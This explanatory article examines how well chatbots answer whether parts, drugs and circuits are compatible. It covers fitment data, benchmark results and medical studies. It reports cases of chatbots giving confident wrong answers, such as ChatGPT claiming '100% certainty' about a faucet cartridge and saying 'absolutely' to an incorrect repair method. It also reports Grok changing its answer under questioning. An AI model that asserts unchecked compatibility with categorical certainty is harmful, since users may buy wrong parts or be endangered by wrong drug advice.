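# How certain chatbots sound when asked whether parts, doses and wiring are compatible

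## What does it take to know that a part fits?

A compatibility question is about whether one physical thing will work safely with another, such as a part with a machine, a drug with a second drug or with a patient, or a wire or power supply with a circuit. People used to take such questions to a parts counter, a pharmacist or an electrician. Many now ask a chatbot, a program built on a language model, which replies fluently whether or not it has checked the answer. Car parts are a good first example because the trade has put a lot of work into recording which parts fit which vehicles (it calls this fitment), much as published interaction data list which drugs mix badly. This makes it fairly easy to see what a correct answer depends on.

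Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether a certain set of front brake pads will fit a 2019 Corran Tourer, an invented car. Pads are the blocks that a caliper squeezes against a spinning metal disc, the rotor, to slow the wheel. Most 2019 Tourers have front rotors 300 mm across, but those with the towing package have 320 mm rotors, which take different pads. The driver has given the correct make, model and year, but the chatbot can't tell from these, or from general knowledge about Tourers, which size this car has.

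The vehicle identification number (VIN) would probably be enough to tell whether a part fits. This 17-character code belongs to only one car, and a parts clerk or a program can use it to look up how the factory built that car. Failing that, the driver can take a wheel off and measure the brake rotor.

The same problem occurs with real cars. The owner of a 2016 Chevrolet Impala wrote in iFixit's *Getting two different size dimensions front rotors* that a shop searching by make, model and year kept finding rotors that were too big, from several brands, until someone entered the VIN and found a smaller one. In *How to Identify Your Brake Rotor Size*, a seller of caliper covers tells buyers to call a dealer with the VIN if their model was sold with several rotor sizes.

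Even the VIN isn't always enough to identify the right part. Lexus used two front rotor and pad designs, which are not interchangeable, on the 2002 and 2003 ES 300. *Front Brake Component Identification* (2004), a Canadian dealer bulletin in Operation CHARM's archive of repair manuals, says that cars built after a certain VIN have the "type B" rotor, but earlier cars may have either type, so somebody has to check. Lexus' *Front Rotor Identification (F-Sport)* (2017) tells technicians to compare the rotors with pictures before ordering. Dealers had replaced the front rotors on some cars to fix a clicking noise, so the part number listed for the VIN may not match the rotors now on the car.

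### Where the answers are on record

Most shoppers see fitment data as menus for year, make and model. The data behind those menus often comes from a file in a format called ACES, the Aftermarket Catalog Exchange Standard. Each ACES entry records that a part number fits a particular vehicle, in a given position and under given conditions. A companion standard, PIES, covers details of the product itself, such as its packaging. The Auto Care Association (2026), the American trade body that maintains both standards, released the current versions, ACES 5.0 and PIES 8.0, in April.

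The Tourer's problem lies in the conditions, which the trade calls qualifiers. The Auto Care Association's *Qualifier database (Qdb)* holds more than 26,000 coded qualifiers for details that the standard vehicle attributes leave out, and suppliers can chain several together. Without the codes, suppliers would have to go back to typing free-text notes, which people misread and software can't easily validate. The table of compatible vehicles in Detroit Axle's *Front Ceramic Brake Pads* has such a note, which restricts 2017 Chrysler Pacifica hybrids to "Models with 12.99 inch (330mm) Front Rotor". If someone copies the row without the note, it becomes false for any Pacifica with a different rotor.

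Car makers also keep their own parts catalogues, which dealers search by VIN. GM expects its technicians to do this for even minor parts. In GM TechLink's *New Diagnostic Strategy* (2025), an issue of the company's newsletter for repair staff, the instructions for ordering a push-button for a Corvette's centre console call for the VIN, the service information and the electronic parts catalogue. The same issue announces a dash cover for the 2024–2025 Equinox EV in two designs, a single piece for cars with Forward Collision Alert and a two-piece version for cars with a head-up display. Choosing between them requires knowing the individual car's options, which the year and model don't show.

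Household appliances have no VIN, and owners tend to trust the model number more than they should. *Why Spare Parts Can Be Complex*, by the British parts seller NWAR, explains that makers often change what is inside an appliance but keep its model number for years, to avoid updating shop displays and websites. One model number can then cover dozens of versions. The serial number or production code distinguishes them, which is why LG invites customers to search its parts store by serial number and why Bosch asks for both the model number and a production code in *Book repair service online*.

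Easy Appliance Parts' *Finding your Model Number* gives a rule for one common numbering scheme. The first two digits of the serial number are the series, and the right part is the one with the highest series number that does not exceed the machine's own. For example, a machine with serial number 2157437135R belongs to series 21. If the catalogue offers parts for series 10, 15, 25 and 30, the owner needs the part for series 15, even though 25 is closer to 21. The seller also cautions against taking the model number from the owner's manual, because one manual often covers several models.

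Part numbers also go out of date. When a maker revises a part, it usually issues a new number, and the old one is "superseded". Good catalogue software links the two. Documoto's *How to Supersede a Part Number* describes adding the old number as a search tag to its replacement or replacements, so that a mechanic who types the old number still finds the new part. Old web pages lack these links, and GM Parts Club's *What a Superseded Part Number Means*, from a dealer that sells GM parts online, warns about forum posts and old diagrams that cite numbers that no longer exist.

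A replacement part number does not always identify a drop-in replacement. Bombardier's *DM9010.05 Supersession List* (2021) has 468 pages of substitutions for a single aircraft, the DHC-8, and sorts them by whether the old and new parts are interchangeable. Some entries form chains, as with a pin whose replacement has a replacement of its own. Two plug housings, numbers 1-640518 and 1-640518-0, are each listed as the other's successor. A program following the list mechanically might loop between them forever, though an engineer would presumably not be troubled by the entries.

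In electronics the usual record is the datasheet, which often covers a whole family of parts. In the 7800 series of voltage regulators, for example, the 7805 puts out 5 volts and the 7812 puts out 12, but they look alike and makers commonly describe them in the same document. Someone can find the right datasheet and still get the wrong answer by reading the wrong row. Component websites also suggest substitutes. According to Romine (2023), in *How to Decode Alternative Parts Data*, these may come from the same part-number group or from another manufacturer, and whether a designer should follow the suggestions depends on several factors.

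### Compatible, incompatible, not established

A compatibility question can have any of three true answers: compatible, incompatible, or not established.

"Compatible" has to mean more than "it bolts on". In 2014 GM recalled 8,208 Buick LaCrosse and Chevrolet Malibu cars because a supplier had put rear rotors into some of the front brake assemblies. The road safety regulator NHTSA recorded that the wrong rotor had the right diameter, so measuring only the diameter would not have revealed the mistake. The rotor fitted the assembly but was 7 mm too thin. General Motors' *NHTSA Notification Campaign No. 14V-240* (2014) reports that the cars braked normally when new, but the thin rotor ran hotter and wore the pads down fast, until a pad could come out of its bracket and further braking would cause the brakes to fail. A worker on the assembly line spotted the mistake by eye.

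A claim that parts are incompatible needs evidence too. For example, GM's engineers confirmed that no software calibration supports both a deleted truck bed and the surround-view camera on certain 2024–2025 Silverado and Sierra pickups, so GM TechLink told dealers that they cannot combine the two. A confirmed conflict like this is much stronger evidence than failing to find the part in a list.

If the driver has given only make, model and year, the correct answer for the Tourer is "not established". The pads either fit that car or they don't, but the person or program answering doesn't have enough information to tell which. Some shops show this answer to customers. Canadian Tire's page for the *PRO-SERIES OE+ Front Brake Rotor with ArmorCoat, 1-pc* displays "UNCONFIRMED FIT" above the product until the shopper adds a vehicle. A chatbot can similarly abstain, which means declining to give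 a verdict on the evidence so far. It can also ask for the VIN, which is usually more helpful.

### Why a chatbot may be unable to check

A chatbot can answer from memory, meaning the patterns its model learned from training text. It can also search the web and read the results, or query a parts catalogue if its operator has connected one. It may also work from a photograph. The form in Bosch's *Search for parts* already fills in an appliance's model number from a phone picture of the rating plate. An answer is grounded if it comes from a document or database consulted for that question. Grounding helps only if the source can settle the question, which a photo of a Tourer's rating plate might do but a photo of the pads in their box won't.

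When a chatbot cannot verify an answer, one of three things has usually gone wrong, and each calls for a different repair.

The user may have left out a fact that decides the answer, as in the Tourer example. Even a perfect catalogue would return two sets of pads for that car, so the chatbot needs to ask the driver for the missing fact rather than search further.

Alternatively, the driver may have supplied the VIN, and Corran's catalogue may have the answer, but the chatbot replied from memory or from an old forum thread without checking the catalogue. It needs to have access to the catalogue and use it. The reference databases behind ACES require a paid subscription, so a general-purpose chatbot is more likely to come across shop listings than the data those listings are based on.

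The remaining possibility is that no record exists. ACES is a format for sharing fitment data, not a source of it. The Auto Care Association's *Will ACES® or the VCdb tell me what vehicles and equipment* answers no. A company that sells a water pump has to research, create or buy the list of vehicles that the pump fits, and if it never does, there is nothing to look up. Records can also go missing on the way to the shop. Walmart's *Automotive fitment* tells suppliers that fitment data might not attach to an item if the item's brand doesn't match the brand in the ACES file. A chatbot reading the product page can't distinguish that item from a pump nobody has researched. Neither case is evidence that the part won't fit, and the remaining options are to measure, ask the maker or abstain.

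It can be hard to tell from outside which of these happened. In *RUFUS giving false compatibility data to customers resulting in returns*, Seller_RF2CRYtDtfXRo, who sells vehicle-specific kits on Amazon, complained that buyers said they had given Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, their year, make and model and been wrongly told that a kit would fit. The seller's most popular listing told shoppers to use the fit checker on the page. An Amazon employee replied that the company's systems, including Rufus, draw on the part-fit data in listings, and that Amazon was testing a way to source compatibility answers directly from sellers. Perhaps Rufus never consulted the fit data, or perhaps the data was incomplete. Another seller in the thread had the opposite complaint, that Rufus had ruled out a component for a 12-volt system when it works on anything up to 48 volts. These are anecdotes from people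 with a grievance, and they can't be used to work out an error rate.

### From "may fit" to "guaranteed to fit"

Suppose the chatbot has only the Tourer's make, model and year, and the user asks about the pads for 300 mm rotors. It could word its reply in any of these ways.

| Wording | What it conveys | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| "may fit" | Nothing known rules it out | Yes, though it helps little |
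| "should fit", "probably fits" | More likely than not | Yes, if most Tourers have 300 mm rotors |
| "fits if your front rotors measure 300 mm" | Settled, on a condition the driver can check | Yes |
| "fits", "yes" | Settled, with no condition | No |
| "guaranteed to fit" | Settled, and somebody stands behind it | No |

The top three rows are hedges, wordings that lower the certainty of a claim or put a condition on it. The conditional hedge is the most useful of them because it states a firm fact about the pads and leaves open only the fact about the car. The bottom two rows are categorical assurances, which present the matter as settled.

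A plain "yes" can go too far just as "guaranteed" can, because both mean that the part fits. In practice, "guaranteed" adds a refund policy. eBay advertises parts as "Guaranteed to fit your ride, every time", which means that a shopper who enters a vehicle and buys a part marked as fitting it can return the part free of charge if it doesn't fit. Tyres and wheels fall outside the scheme, yet eBay still puts a tick on the ones it considers compatible. The tick means the same thing about fit in both cases, and only the refund terms differ. In eSeller365's *Q&A With Chris Prill, VP of eBay Motors*, Prill acknowledged that a part may, rarely, carry the green "Fits" tick in error, and said the scheme would still cover it. Summit Racing offers a similar "Guaranteed Fitment", based on year, make and model data from manufacturers. For a Tourer, that information leaves two candidates.

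A guarantee that a part fits mostly settles who pays if it doesn't, though the word's legal meaning is a separate matter. Saying that the part "fits" already makes the full claim about compatibility. A general-purpose chatbot can't take the part back, so when it writes "guaranteed to fit", the word "guaranteed" adds little besides emphasis.

Suppose four in five Tourers have the 300 mm rotors. A chatbot that answers "yes" to every owner who asks whether the 300 mm pads fit will be right 80% of the time, but the fifth owner gets the same answer as the other four and has no reason to measure anything. "Probably, but check the rotor size" would have been true for all five. People do seem to treat a plain "yes" as settled. A seller in the Rufus thread quoted the kind of comment that comes back with returned goods: "Amazon said it fit - but it doesn't".

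## How often are chatbots wrong about which part fits?

The sellers who complained about Rufus mostly saw the returned goods, not the answers that led to the returns. A few people, usually out of annoyance, have published the question, the reply and how the error was discovered, which makes the mistake easier to judge.

### Wrong answers on record

In December 2025 the blogger Philip Greenspun, in *Artificial stupidity meets the bathtub faucet*, described looking for a new cartridge, the valve inside a faucet that controls the water. Greenspun sent ChatGPT a photo of the top of the old one. ChatGPT identified the faucet with "100% certainty" and recommended Pfister-brand cartridges, but these were plastic and lacked the old cartridge's splined (ridged) top. When Greenspun pointed this out, ChatGPT recommended another Pfister cartridge, which was meant for a sink.

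The man at the counter of a local plumbing supplier quickly found a cartridge with matching dimensions from a different brand, Phylrich. Greenspun asked ChatGPT about this part, but it still recommended Pfister. It put the number of ridges on the Phylrich cartridge at 12, then counted 20 on the old one from close-up photos. Phylrich's page lists 16, and Greenspun also counted 16. He ordered two cartridges from Phylrich for $155, and they fitted and worked.

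Another chatbot, Grok, had correctly named the cartridge's brand as Phylrich after seeing only the top of it. When Greenspun questioned the answer, Grok changed it to Newport Brass or Jaclo. After seeing a photo of the whole cartridge, it changed its answer again, to American Standard or Pfister.

Phylrich later told Greenspun that it had never made a faucet like that. ChatGPT's explanation was that many faucet brands used to buy their cartridges from the same suppliers, which seems plausible. If so, ChatGPT had tried to answer a harder question than it needed to, because the man at the counter only had to know which cartridge had the same dimensions, not who made the faucet.

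The car site Jalopnik's *Please Don't Trust ChatGPT For Car Repair Advice, Or Anything, Really* describes a mistake ChatGPT made about whether a part will pass through a hole. The writer asked how to replace the lifters, small parts that help open the engine's valves, in a 1988 Jeep Comanche with the 4.0-litre six-cylinder engine. ChatGPT answered that the cylinder head could stay on unless a lifter was stuck or damaged. According to both the factory manual and the Haynes repair manual, the head has to come off. The writer then asked directly whether the job was possible with the head in place, and ChatGPT's reply began "Yes — you can absolutely replace the lifters".

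The advice would have worked on Jeep's 2.5-litre four-cylinder engine, where a mechanic can pull the lifters out through the pushrod holes, but on the six-cylinder those holes are too small. The problem is similar to the one with the Tourer's two rotor sizes, but here the user had named the right engine and ChatGPT still gave an answer that suits the other one.

FixBot, a repair assistant that iFixit built around its own guides and manuals, made a different kind of mistake. Sean Hollister tested it for his Verge review, *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*, by asking about an old Sony monitor that only powered on when someone nudged the cord. FixBot didn't ask about the cord until Hollister brought it up. It recommended removing the main circuit board and re-melting the solder joints for the power circuitry, but that board doesn't contain the power circuitry, and the fault was in the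 cord.

FixBot sounded more careful than ChatGPT, but it hedged about the wrong thing. It said the cord "might be part of the issue" and then called the cracked solder joints a common root cause. When Hollister sent a photo, FixBot reported signs of a crack, though Andy King, who founded the reference site CRT Database, told Hollister that the joints were fine. FixBot also put two steps in the wrong order. It suggested discharging the picture tube's high-voltage anode first and opening up the monitor afterwards, but nobody can reach that part until the monitor is open.

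It did somewhat better on a Nintendo 64 console, for which iFixit already had a guide. But it still left out the guide's instruction to remove the front feet first, and they fell onto the floor.

Shoppers have also described mistakes by stores' chatbots. In the Rufus thread that Seller_RF2CRYtDtfXRo started, another seller recalled asking Rufus, as a customer, to show only equipment of a certain height. The seller bought what it recommended and spent hours assembling it, then found it was the wrong height and had to take it apart to return it.

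These accounts can't provide an error rate, because few people write a blog post when a part fits. Jalopnik's writer did record the successes. ChatGPT recognised, for example, that a 1974 Volkswagen Super Beetle has no coolant to change and that the battery of a 2005 Chrysler Sebring comes out through the wheel well. It got four of the article's five main questions more or less right, but the writer had picked several of the five as tricks. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, told Hollister that FixBot had assisted with 15,000 successful repairs during its trial period. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed repairs.

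### Part numbers that don't exist

In most of these cases the chatbot chose a real part or procedure that was wrong for the job. A chatbot might also name a part that no manufacturer ever made, which would be a hallucination, a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no source.

Shop workers say customers bring them chatbots' mistakes. Motor1's *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out* is mainly about an employee of the parts chain AutoZone who told a customer that the shop didn't carry a product. He came back a few minutes later and insisted that AI had told him it did. The article also quotes a commenter from a paint department who says customers bring in colour names and numbers, generated by ChatGPT, "that don't exist".

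Motor1's *Man Asks Autozone Worker A Question. The Worker Recommends Lucas* is about another AutoZone employee, Antonio, who said that when customers shop with ChatGPT, "most of the time" they end up returning something and the staff have to look up what they really need. In the same message he called it "a 50/50", so he was probably estimating. A commenter described fetching ten different filters for a man who would rely only on ChatGPT.

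This evidence is weak because most of it is anonymous and second-hand, and none of these accounts reproduces a chatbot's answer containing an invented part number. Greenspun's post comes closest to a clear first-hand case. Grok suggested that the faucet was a "Phylrich Regency" or "Phylrich Versailles", and a Google search for those names turned up no faucet with two spouts like the one in the bathroom. But those are names of product lines rather than part numbers, and a failed search doesn't prove that a discontinued product never existed.

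The lack of documented cases doesn't show that invented part numbers are rare, because these errors may be caught before anyone buys a part. A clerk who types in a number that doesn't exist finds nothing, and the customer has wasted a trip. If the number is real but belongs to the wrong part, the customer can buy it and discover the mistake with the car or the faucet in pieces. People are probably more likely to complain about the second kind of error because it causes more trouble.

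A 2023 column in the trade publication Auto Service World reported that ChatGPT could name good brands of brake pad for a late-model Audi A4 but "came up empty" when asked to match part numbers across manufacturers. The columnist counted this as a shortcoming, but ChatGPT was answering from memory, and making up a list would have been worse.

Supplying genuine numbers doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In *Artificial Intelligence not so intelligent*, RatDog (2026), a Corvette owner, reports giving ChatGPT the car's VIN, trim tag and engine numbers. ChatGPT described a Sunfire Yellow coupe with black seats, a black top and "numbers matching", a collectors' term meaning that the car still has its original engine. The post's title shows that the owner was unimpressed with the answer.

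### Tests of shopping advice

To measure how often chatbots are wrong about fit, a tester would need to check a chatbot's answers to a large, typical sample of fit questions against a catalogue or a measured part. No published test seems to do quite this. The closest tests report headline figures from about 1% to 86%, and the spread depends more on what the testers counted than on how good the chatbots were.

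The figure of 1% comes from car recommendations. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, used 149 Reddit requests from early 2019 for advice on which car to buy. Each person had a firm requirement about the transmission or which wheels the engine drives. Seven models answered every request three times, which gave 3,129 answers. Hallak and colleagues then checked the recommended cars against American and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications.

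| Model | Requirement met | Confirmed conflict | Unresolved or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama 70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Qwen 80B | 57 | 3 | 387 |
| Nemotron 49B | 59 | 3 | 385 |
| Llama 8B | 36 | 5 | 406 |
| Ministral 14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| All seven | 356 | 34 | 2,739 |

The 34 confirmed conflicts are 1.1% of the answers, and half of them came from one small model. But almost 88% of the answers are in the last column. In some of these, the model corrected itself or openly told the user about a trade-off. In many others, there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the car met the requirement. If every answer in that column were a conflict, the rate would be 89%. That is unlikely, but the data alone don't rule out most rates between 1.1% and 89%. Similarly, the zero for GPT-5.4 means only that the check found no violations, and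 367 of its 447 answers have no confirmed result.

Leaving out the last column and dividing 34 by the 390 settled answers, which gives 8.7%, would also be misleading. Those answers were settled because the records happened to cover the exact car, and there's no reason to think they are typical.

So many answers stayed open because one model name can cover several versions of a car. Suppose a chatbot recommends a Corran Tourer to someone who needs a manual gearbox, and Corran sold the Tourer with both manual and automatic gearboxes. Until the gearbox is specified, the recommendation neither meets nor violates the requirement. Makers also sell different versions in different countries, and 75 of the 149 requests didn't make clear where the person would buy the car. Even with government databases to hand, Hallak and colleagues had to answer "not established" thousands of times.

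Another reason for caution is that an AI assistant reviewed the answers, rather than a panel of human experts. It read every answer that the automatic rules had flagged as a possible conflict and a fixed sample of 70 that had apparently passed.

The same team ran a simpler check on headphones. The seven models gave 924 answers to 44 requests that specified wireless, Bluetooth or wired headphones. Manufacturers' information confirmed that 795 answers had the right kind of connection, and the other 129 couldn't be confirmed either way. This is encouraging, but whether headphones are wireless is among the easiest compatibility facts to get right, and it often appears in the product's name. The check didn't cover whether the headphones would work with a particular phone or amplifier.

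Recommending a product is also easier, in one way, than judging a given one, because a chatbot that can suggest any car can stick to cars with well-documented specifications. If someone asks about their own 2019 Tourer, the chatbot can't substitute a better-documented car.

Hallak and colleagues also tested the models on choosing from a list. Each of 500 shopping searches came with four product titles, one that people had labeled an exact match and three they had labeled irrelevant. Claude picked the match 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, while guessing would get 25%. These results may overstate how often the models were wrong, because the test cut the titles to 120 characters, some labels were probably wrong, and unreadable replies may have counted as misses.

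Chatbots score much lower on harder questions. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tests how well models search the open web for products that meet many requirements at once, such as size, power, compatibility and supported accessories. Of its 145 tasks, 48 are about safety, including hazards such as putting a metal container in an oven's microwave mode. Thirty-five experts spent over 1,000 hours on the test. For each shopping question, people checked candidate products against a list of requirements and kept the ones that met them all. For a question about a gaming mouse, they kept 3 of 34 candidates.

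GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82% on finding the right products. It's tempting to conclude that more than four in five of their recommendations were wrong, but the score, called F1, doesn't work like that. It combines precision, the share of the chatbot's suggestions that are on the approved list, with recall, the share of the approved list that the chatbot found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

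A chatbot that recommends just one of the three approved mice has a precision of 100%, because it recommended nothing unsuitable. But its recall is only one in three, so it scores 50%. If it also recommends three unsuitable mice, its score falls to 29%.

Tou and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard by removing questions that most of the models they tried could answer, and questions with more than ten valid products. This makes sense if the aim is to tell strong models apart and leave room for improvement, but the scores don't reflect ordinary shopping, where many questions are easy and several products would work.

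The largest number comes from Product.ai, a startup whose business is checking product claims against evidence. In September 2026 it reported that 86% of shopping questions produced a "factual conflict". *Study* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, covered this under a headline saying that AI shopping assistants "Are Wrong 86% of the Time", but Product.ai's study doesn't support that reading.

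According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai put 220 questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 responses, or about 40 per question. The 86% is the share of questions, not responses, that produced a repeatable conflict, which the definition quoted by Cawley says includes specifications that the chatbots "couldn't agree on". A question therefore counts even if seven of the eight versions give a laptop's correct weight and only one keeps giving a different weight.

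The more answers a question gets, the more likely it is that some of them conflict. If each of the eight versions were right on 80% of questions, and their mistakes were unrelated, all eight would be right on only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the questions. At least one would be wrong on the other 83%, which is close to Product.ai's conflict rate of 86%. That rate is therefore compatible with a much lower rate of error, although this calculation can't recover the chatbots' true accuracy because they probably share many of their mistakes. Comparisons of two products also contain more details to disagree about, which may help explain why they led to conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions.

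Checking for disagreement can also miss errors, because all eight versions may repeat the same wrong specification from the same old web page.

Product.ai checked one kind of answer, prices, against current listings. Of the 913 prices it could verify, 85% matched, and the rest were off by a median of $300. That error rate may not apply to answers about which part fits, because prices change far more often than the dimensions of a brake rotor.

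The News International also gives rates of "costly errors", without defining the term. They range from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini, and Claude's rate fell from 44% on the free version to 21% on the paid one. These gaps suggest that the choice of chatbot matters a lot. But the questions were about products such as laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuums, and the company behind the data sells fact-checking for product claims, so it benefits if those claims look unreliable. The data may still be accurate, but these are reasons to want a test from someone else, with questions about fit.

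### Checking a circuit against its datasheets

Tests in electronics can check compatibility more directly, because the tester can give the model the documents that contain the answer. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) did this with seven designs for small electronic devices, such as air monitors, health monitors and location trackers. The designs drew on 34 datasheets totaling 1,210 pages.

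In one example, a solar panel feeds a voltage regulator, which powers a small processor and two sensors, and the sensors send their readings to the processor. These parts work together only if each receives a voltage it can use, the regulator supplies enough power for everything connected to it, the chips use compatible signals, and all the parts tolerate the same temperatures.

Qiao and Dick's system, DEVICES, splits the work into stages:

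1. Engineers write the rules in advance. For each type of connection, a rule lists the figures needed, how to compare them, and what to use if a datasheet leaves one out.
2. A language model turns the designer's plain description into a map of which parts share a power supply, a data line or the same surroundings. An ordinary program checks that the map is well formed.
3. For each shared connection, the model picks out the figures that the rules call for, from a structured store of facts extracted from the datasheets. It points to each figure by a reference code instead of retyping it, so it can't miscopy a number. The system also leaves out figures that belong only to other versions of the same chip.
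4. The model writes a short program that applies the rules, and the computer runs it. The model itself does none of the arithmetic.

One of the rules covers the voltage that a chip uses to signal a "1" to another chip. The sender's lowest possible voltage must be at least the lowest that the receiver recognises as a 1, and the sender's highest must not exceed the highest that the receiver accepts. For example, a sender that puts out between 2.4 and 3.3 volts passes with a receiver that accepts 2.0 to 3.6. If the sender could reach 5 volts, the pair would fail, even though the receiver would still read the signal as a 1.

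Checking power takes more steps because demands add up along the chain. The program starts with the parts furthest from the source, such as the sensors. It adds their peak demands, allows for conversion losses, and counts the total as demand on whatever supplies them. The check fails if the total exceeds what that supply can deliver in the worst case.

Qiao and Dick compared DEVICES with two simpler approaches. In the first, they uploaded all the datasheets, described the connections and asked whether everything was compatible, as an engineer in a hurry might. The second added the written rules but still gave the model the complete datasheets all at once.

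| What the model had to work with | Checks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Full datasheets and a plain request | 14.9% |
| Full datasheets and the written rules | 62.7% |
| The written rules and selected figures, in stages | 97.5% |

With the plain request, the model often skipped checks or left out figures it needed. It also sometimes tested a requirement in one run and ignored it in the next. The written rules fixed much of this because they told the model what to check.

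The model still made errors when it had the rules, because it sometimes combined figures that didn't belong together. In one case it used the current rating of pins that tolerate 5 volts with the signal voltages of 3.3-volt pins, both of which were in the documents. Choosing the relevant figures beforehand and placing them next to the rule that uses them removed most of these errors. It also reduced the amount of text the model had to read by a factor of 8.6.

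In all three set-ups, Qiao and Dick found no case of the model using figures from outside the documents it had been given. It failed by omitting figures or picking the wrong ones. Similarly, most of the trouble in Greenspun's and Jalopnik's cases came from real parts and facts used in the wrong place.

The scoring behind the 14.9% was very strict. A check counted as correct only if the model used the right figures, followed the required procedure and reached the right conclusion. If the model correctly declared two chips compatible but had looked up the wrong voltage, the check failed. Checks the model never ran also failed. A model could correctly call a design compatible after passing only a sixth of the checks, and it would score about 17%. The 14.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model's verdicts were wrong 85% of the time, and Qiao and Dick don't report separately how often they were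 wrong.

The comparison also put the plain request at some disadvantage, because Qiao and Dick marked it against rules that the model hadn't seen. They argue, correctly, that ordinary users don't write such rules, but the gap between 14.9% and 62.7% still partly reflects whether the model was given them. The 97.5% figure comes from only seven designs, in a test that the system's inventors ran. DEVICES also can't yet handle switching regulators, a common type of power supply, because their datasheets often give the efficiency as a graph.

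Still, strict scoring makes sense for compatibility. An engineer who signs off a design after checking one voltage out of six may turn out to be right, but nobody should rely on the signature. Someone at home who uploads two datasheets and asks "will these work together?" is in effect making the plain request. The reply may well be a correct "yes", but the user can't tell from it whether the model compared all the figures that matter or only the first few it found. If the model skipped a check that would have failed, the user may not find out until the board is dead.

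## How reliable are answers about doses, drug mixtures and wiring?

A wrong answer about a circuit board usually ruins only the board, but a wrong "yes" about a drug or a mains cable can injure someone. That is probably why researchers have tested chatbots much more on medicines than on car parts. They also have good references for checking answers about medicines, such as Lexicomp and Micromedex, databases that record which drugs interact and how seriously.

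### Drug interactions

Patients having surgery often receive several new drugs within a few hours, on top of the medicines they already take. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the free version of GPT-5 could spot dangerous combinations. OpenEvidence, an AI medical search tool, wrote 40 fictional cases for the test, and an anaesthesiologist checked them. One case involved a 73-year-old vascular bypass patient whose drugs were fluoxetine, an antidepressant, and methadone, an opioid.

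Each prompt asked whether there were any clinically relevant interactions. A reply passed only if it named every interaction that Lexicomp rates as needing at least monitoring and gave suitable advice on managing it. GPT-5 passed on 39 of the 40 cases in the first run and 37 in a second run later that day, or 95% overall. Each of the four failed replies found at least one major interaction but left something out. In the second run, for example, GPT-5 didn't mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone.

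The four failures came from four different cases, so GPT-5, given the same wording both times, passed each of those cases in one run and failed it in the other. A doctor who asks once sees only one of the two replies. Another hospital test, *Can artificial intelligence assist in identifying drug interactions in critically ill patients*, compared ChatGPT 4.0 with two standard databases on 30 patients and also cited poor reproducibility as a reason for caution.

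A score of 95% is impressive, but every case contained a known interaction, so the test didn't measure how often GPT-5 would warn about a harmless pair. Such false alarms can also do damage if they lead someone to stop a medicine they need. The cases also left out patients' other illnesses and allergies.

The prompts also made the job easier by asking about interactions directly. Patients often don't know to ask. *RxSafeBench* (2025) has 2,443 simulated consultations, some of which contain a drug conflict that the model has to notice from context. The best proprietary model on the 1,380 interaction cases, GPT-4, got 30% of them right. On the other 1,063 cases, in which something about the patient makes a drug unsuitable, the best was ChatGLM-Turbo with 46%. Both models are much older than GPT-5, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the harder task.

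Earlier studies suggest that a chatbot's measured accuracy depends heavily on the cases chosen. Lee and colleagues mention one study in which an early version of ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 common drug interactions, and another in which GPT-3.5 caught between 6% and 16% of interactions in data from real hospital patients. Textbook pairs appear widely online, but a real patient may take ten drugs, which makes 45 pairs to check.

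### Accurate but incomplete

Patients who take cancer drugs at home have to manage storage, side effects and interactions themselves. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four plain questions about each of 20 such drugs, asking each one three times. They compared the replies with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses to advise patients.

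| Chatbot | Average accuracy | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 92.7% | 60.2% |
| Gemini | 97.6% | 69.3% |

The accuracy figures include only points covered by both the reply and the fact sheet. Suppose the fact sheet lists ten points about interactions, and a reply covers six of them, with five right and one half right. Its accuracy is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%, and its completeness is 60%, which are roughly Copilot's averages. If the reply also contained a false claim about something the fact sheet doesn't discuss, its accuracy score would stay the same.

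Both chatbots gave their most accurate but least complete answers when asked whether to take any precautions with a drug. A reply that lists three correct precautions but omits a fourth still looks trustworthy, and a patient can't tell from it that anything is missing.

The study came out in June 2026, but the replies date from June 2024, when Copilot ran on GPT-4 and Gemini ran on a small model called 1.5 Flash. Newer models may well leave out less.

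Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, found nearly the opposite pattern. In March 2025, they gave the three chatbots 76 questions that members of the public had posted in Thai, mostly on health websites and a large web forum. Clinical pharmacists judged the replies generally complete, but only about half of those from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) were fully correct, the highest share of the three.

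The difference is partly due to definitions. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues counted a reply as complete if it addressed every part of the question, even if it did so wrongly. The questions were also messier, with slang, local brand names and requests to identify a pill from its appearance. All three chatbots did badly at questions about children's medicines and at identifying drugs, a task much like naming a faucet cartridge from a photo.

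High-risk replies were rare. They were most common in the pregnancy and breastfeeding category, at about one per chatbot. In those replies, none of the three chatbots recommended contraception to someone taking a drug that calls for it, which could expose a fetus to harm if the person became pregnant.

The pharmacists also asked 19 of the questions again after one, seven and 14 days. The scores hardly changed, and a chatbot that had got a question wrong kept getting it wrong. People sometimes ask twice to see whether the answer changes. That would have exposed GPT-5's omissions in the anaesthesia cases, but here it would have made a wrong answer look confirmed.

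### Doses

The right dose depends on the patient as well as the drug. An amount that suits a healthy adult may be too much for a child or for someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The question "is 500 mg safe?" therefore leaves out details needed to answer it, as does the question about a 2019 Tourer.

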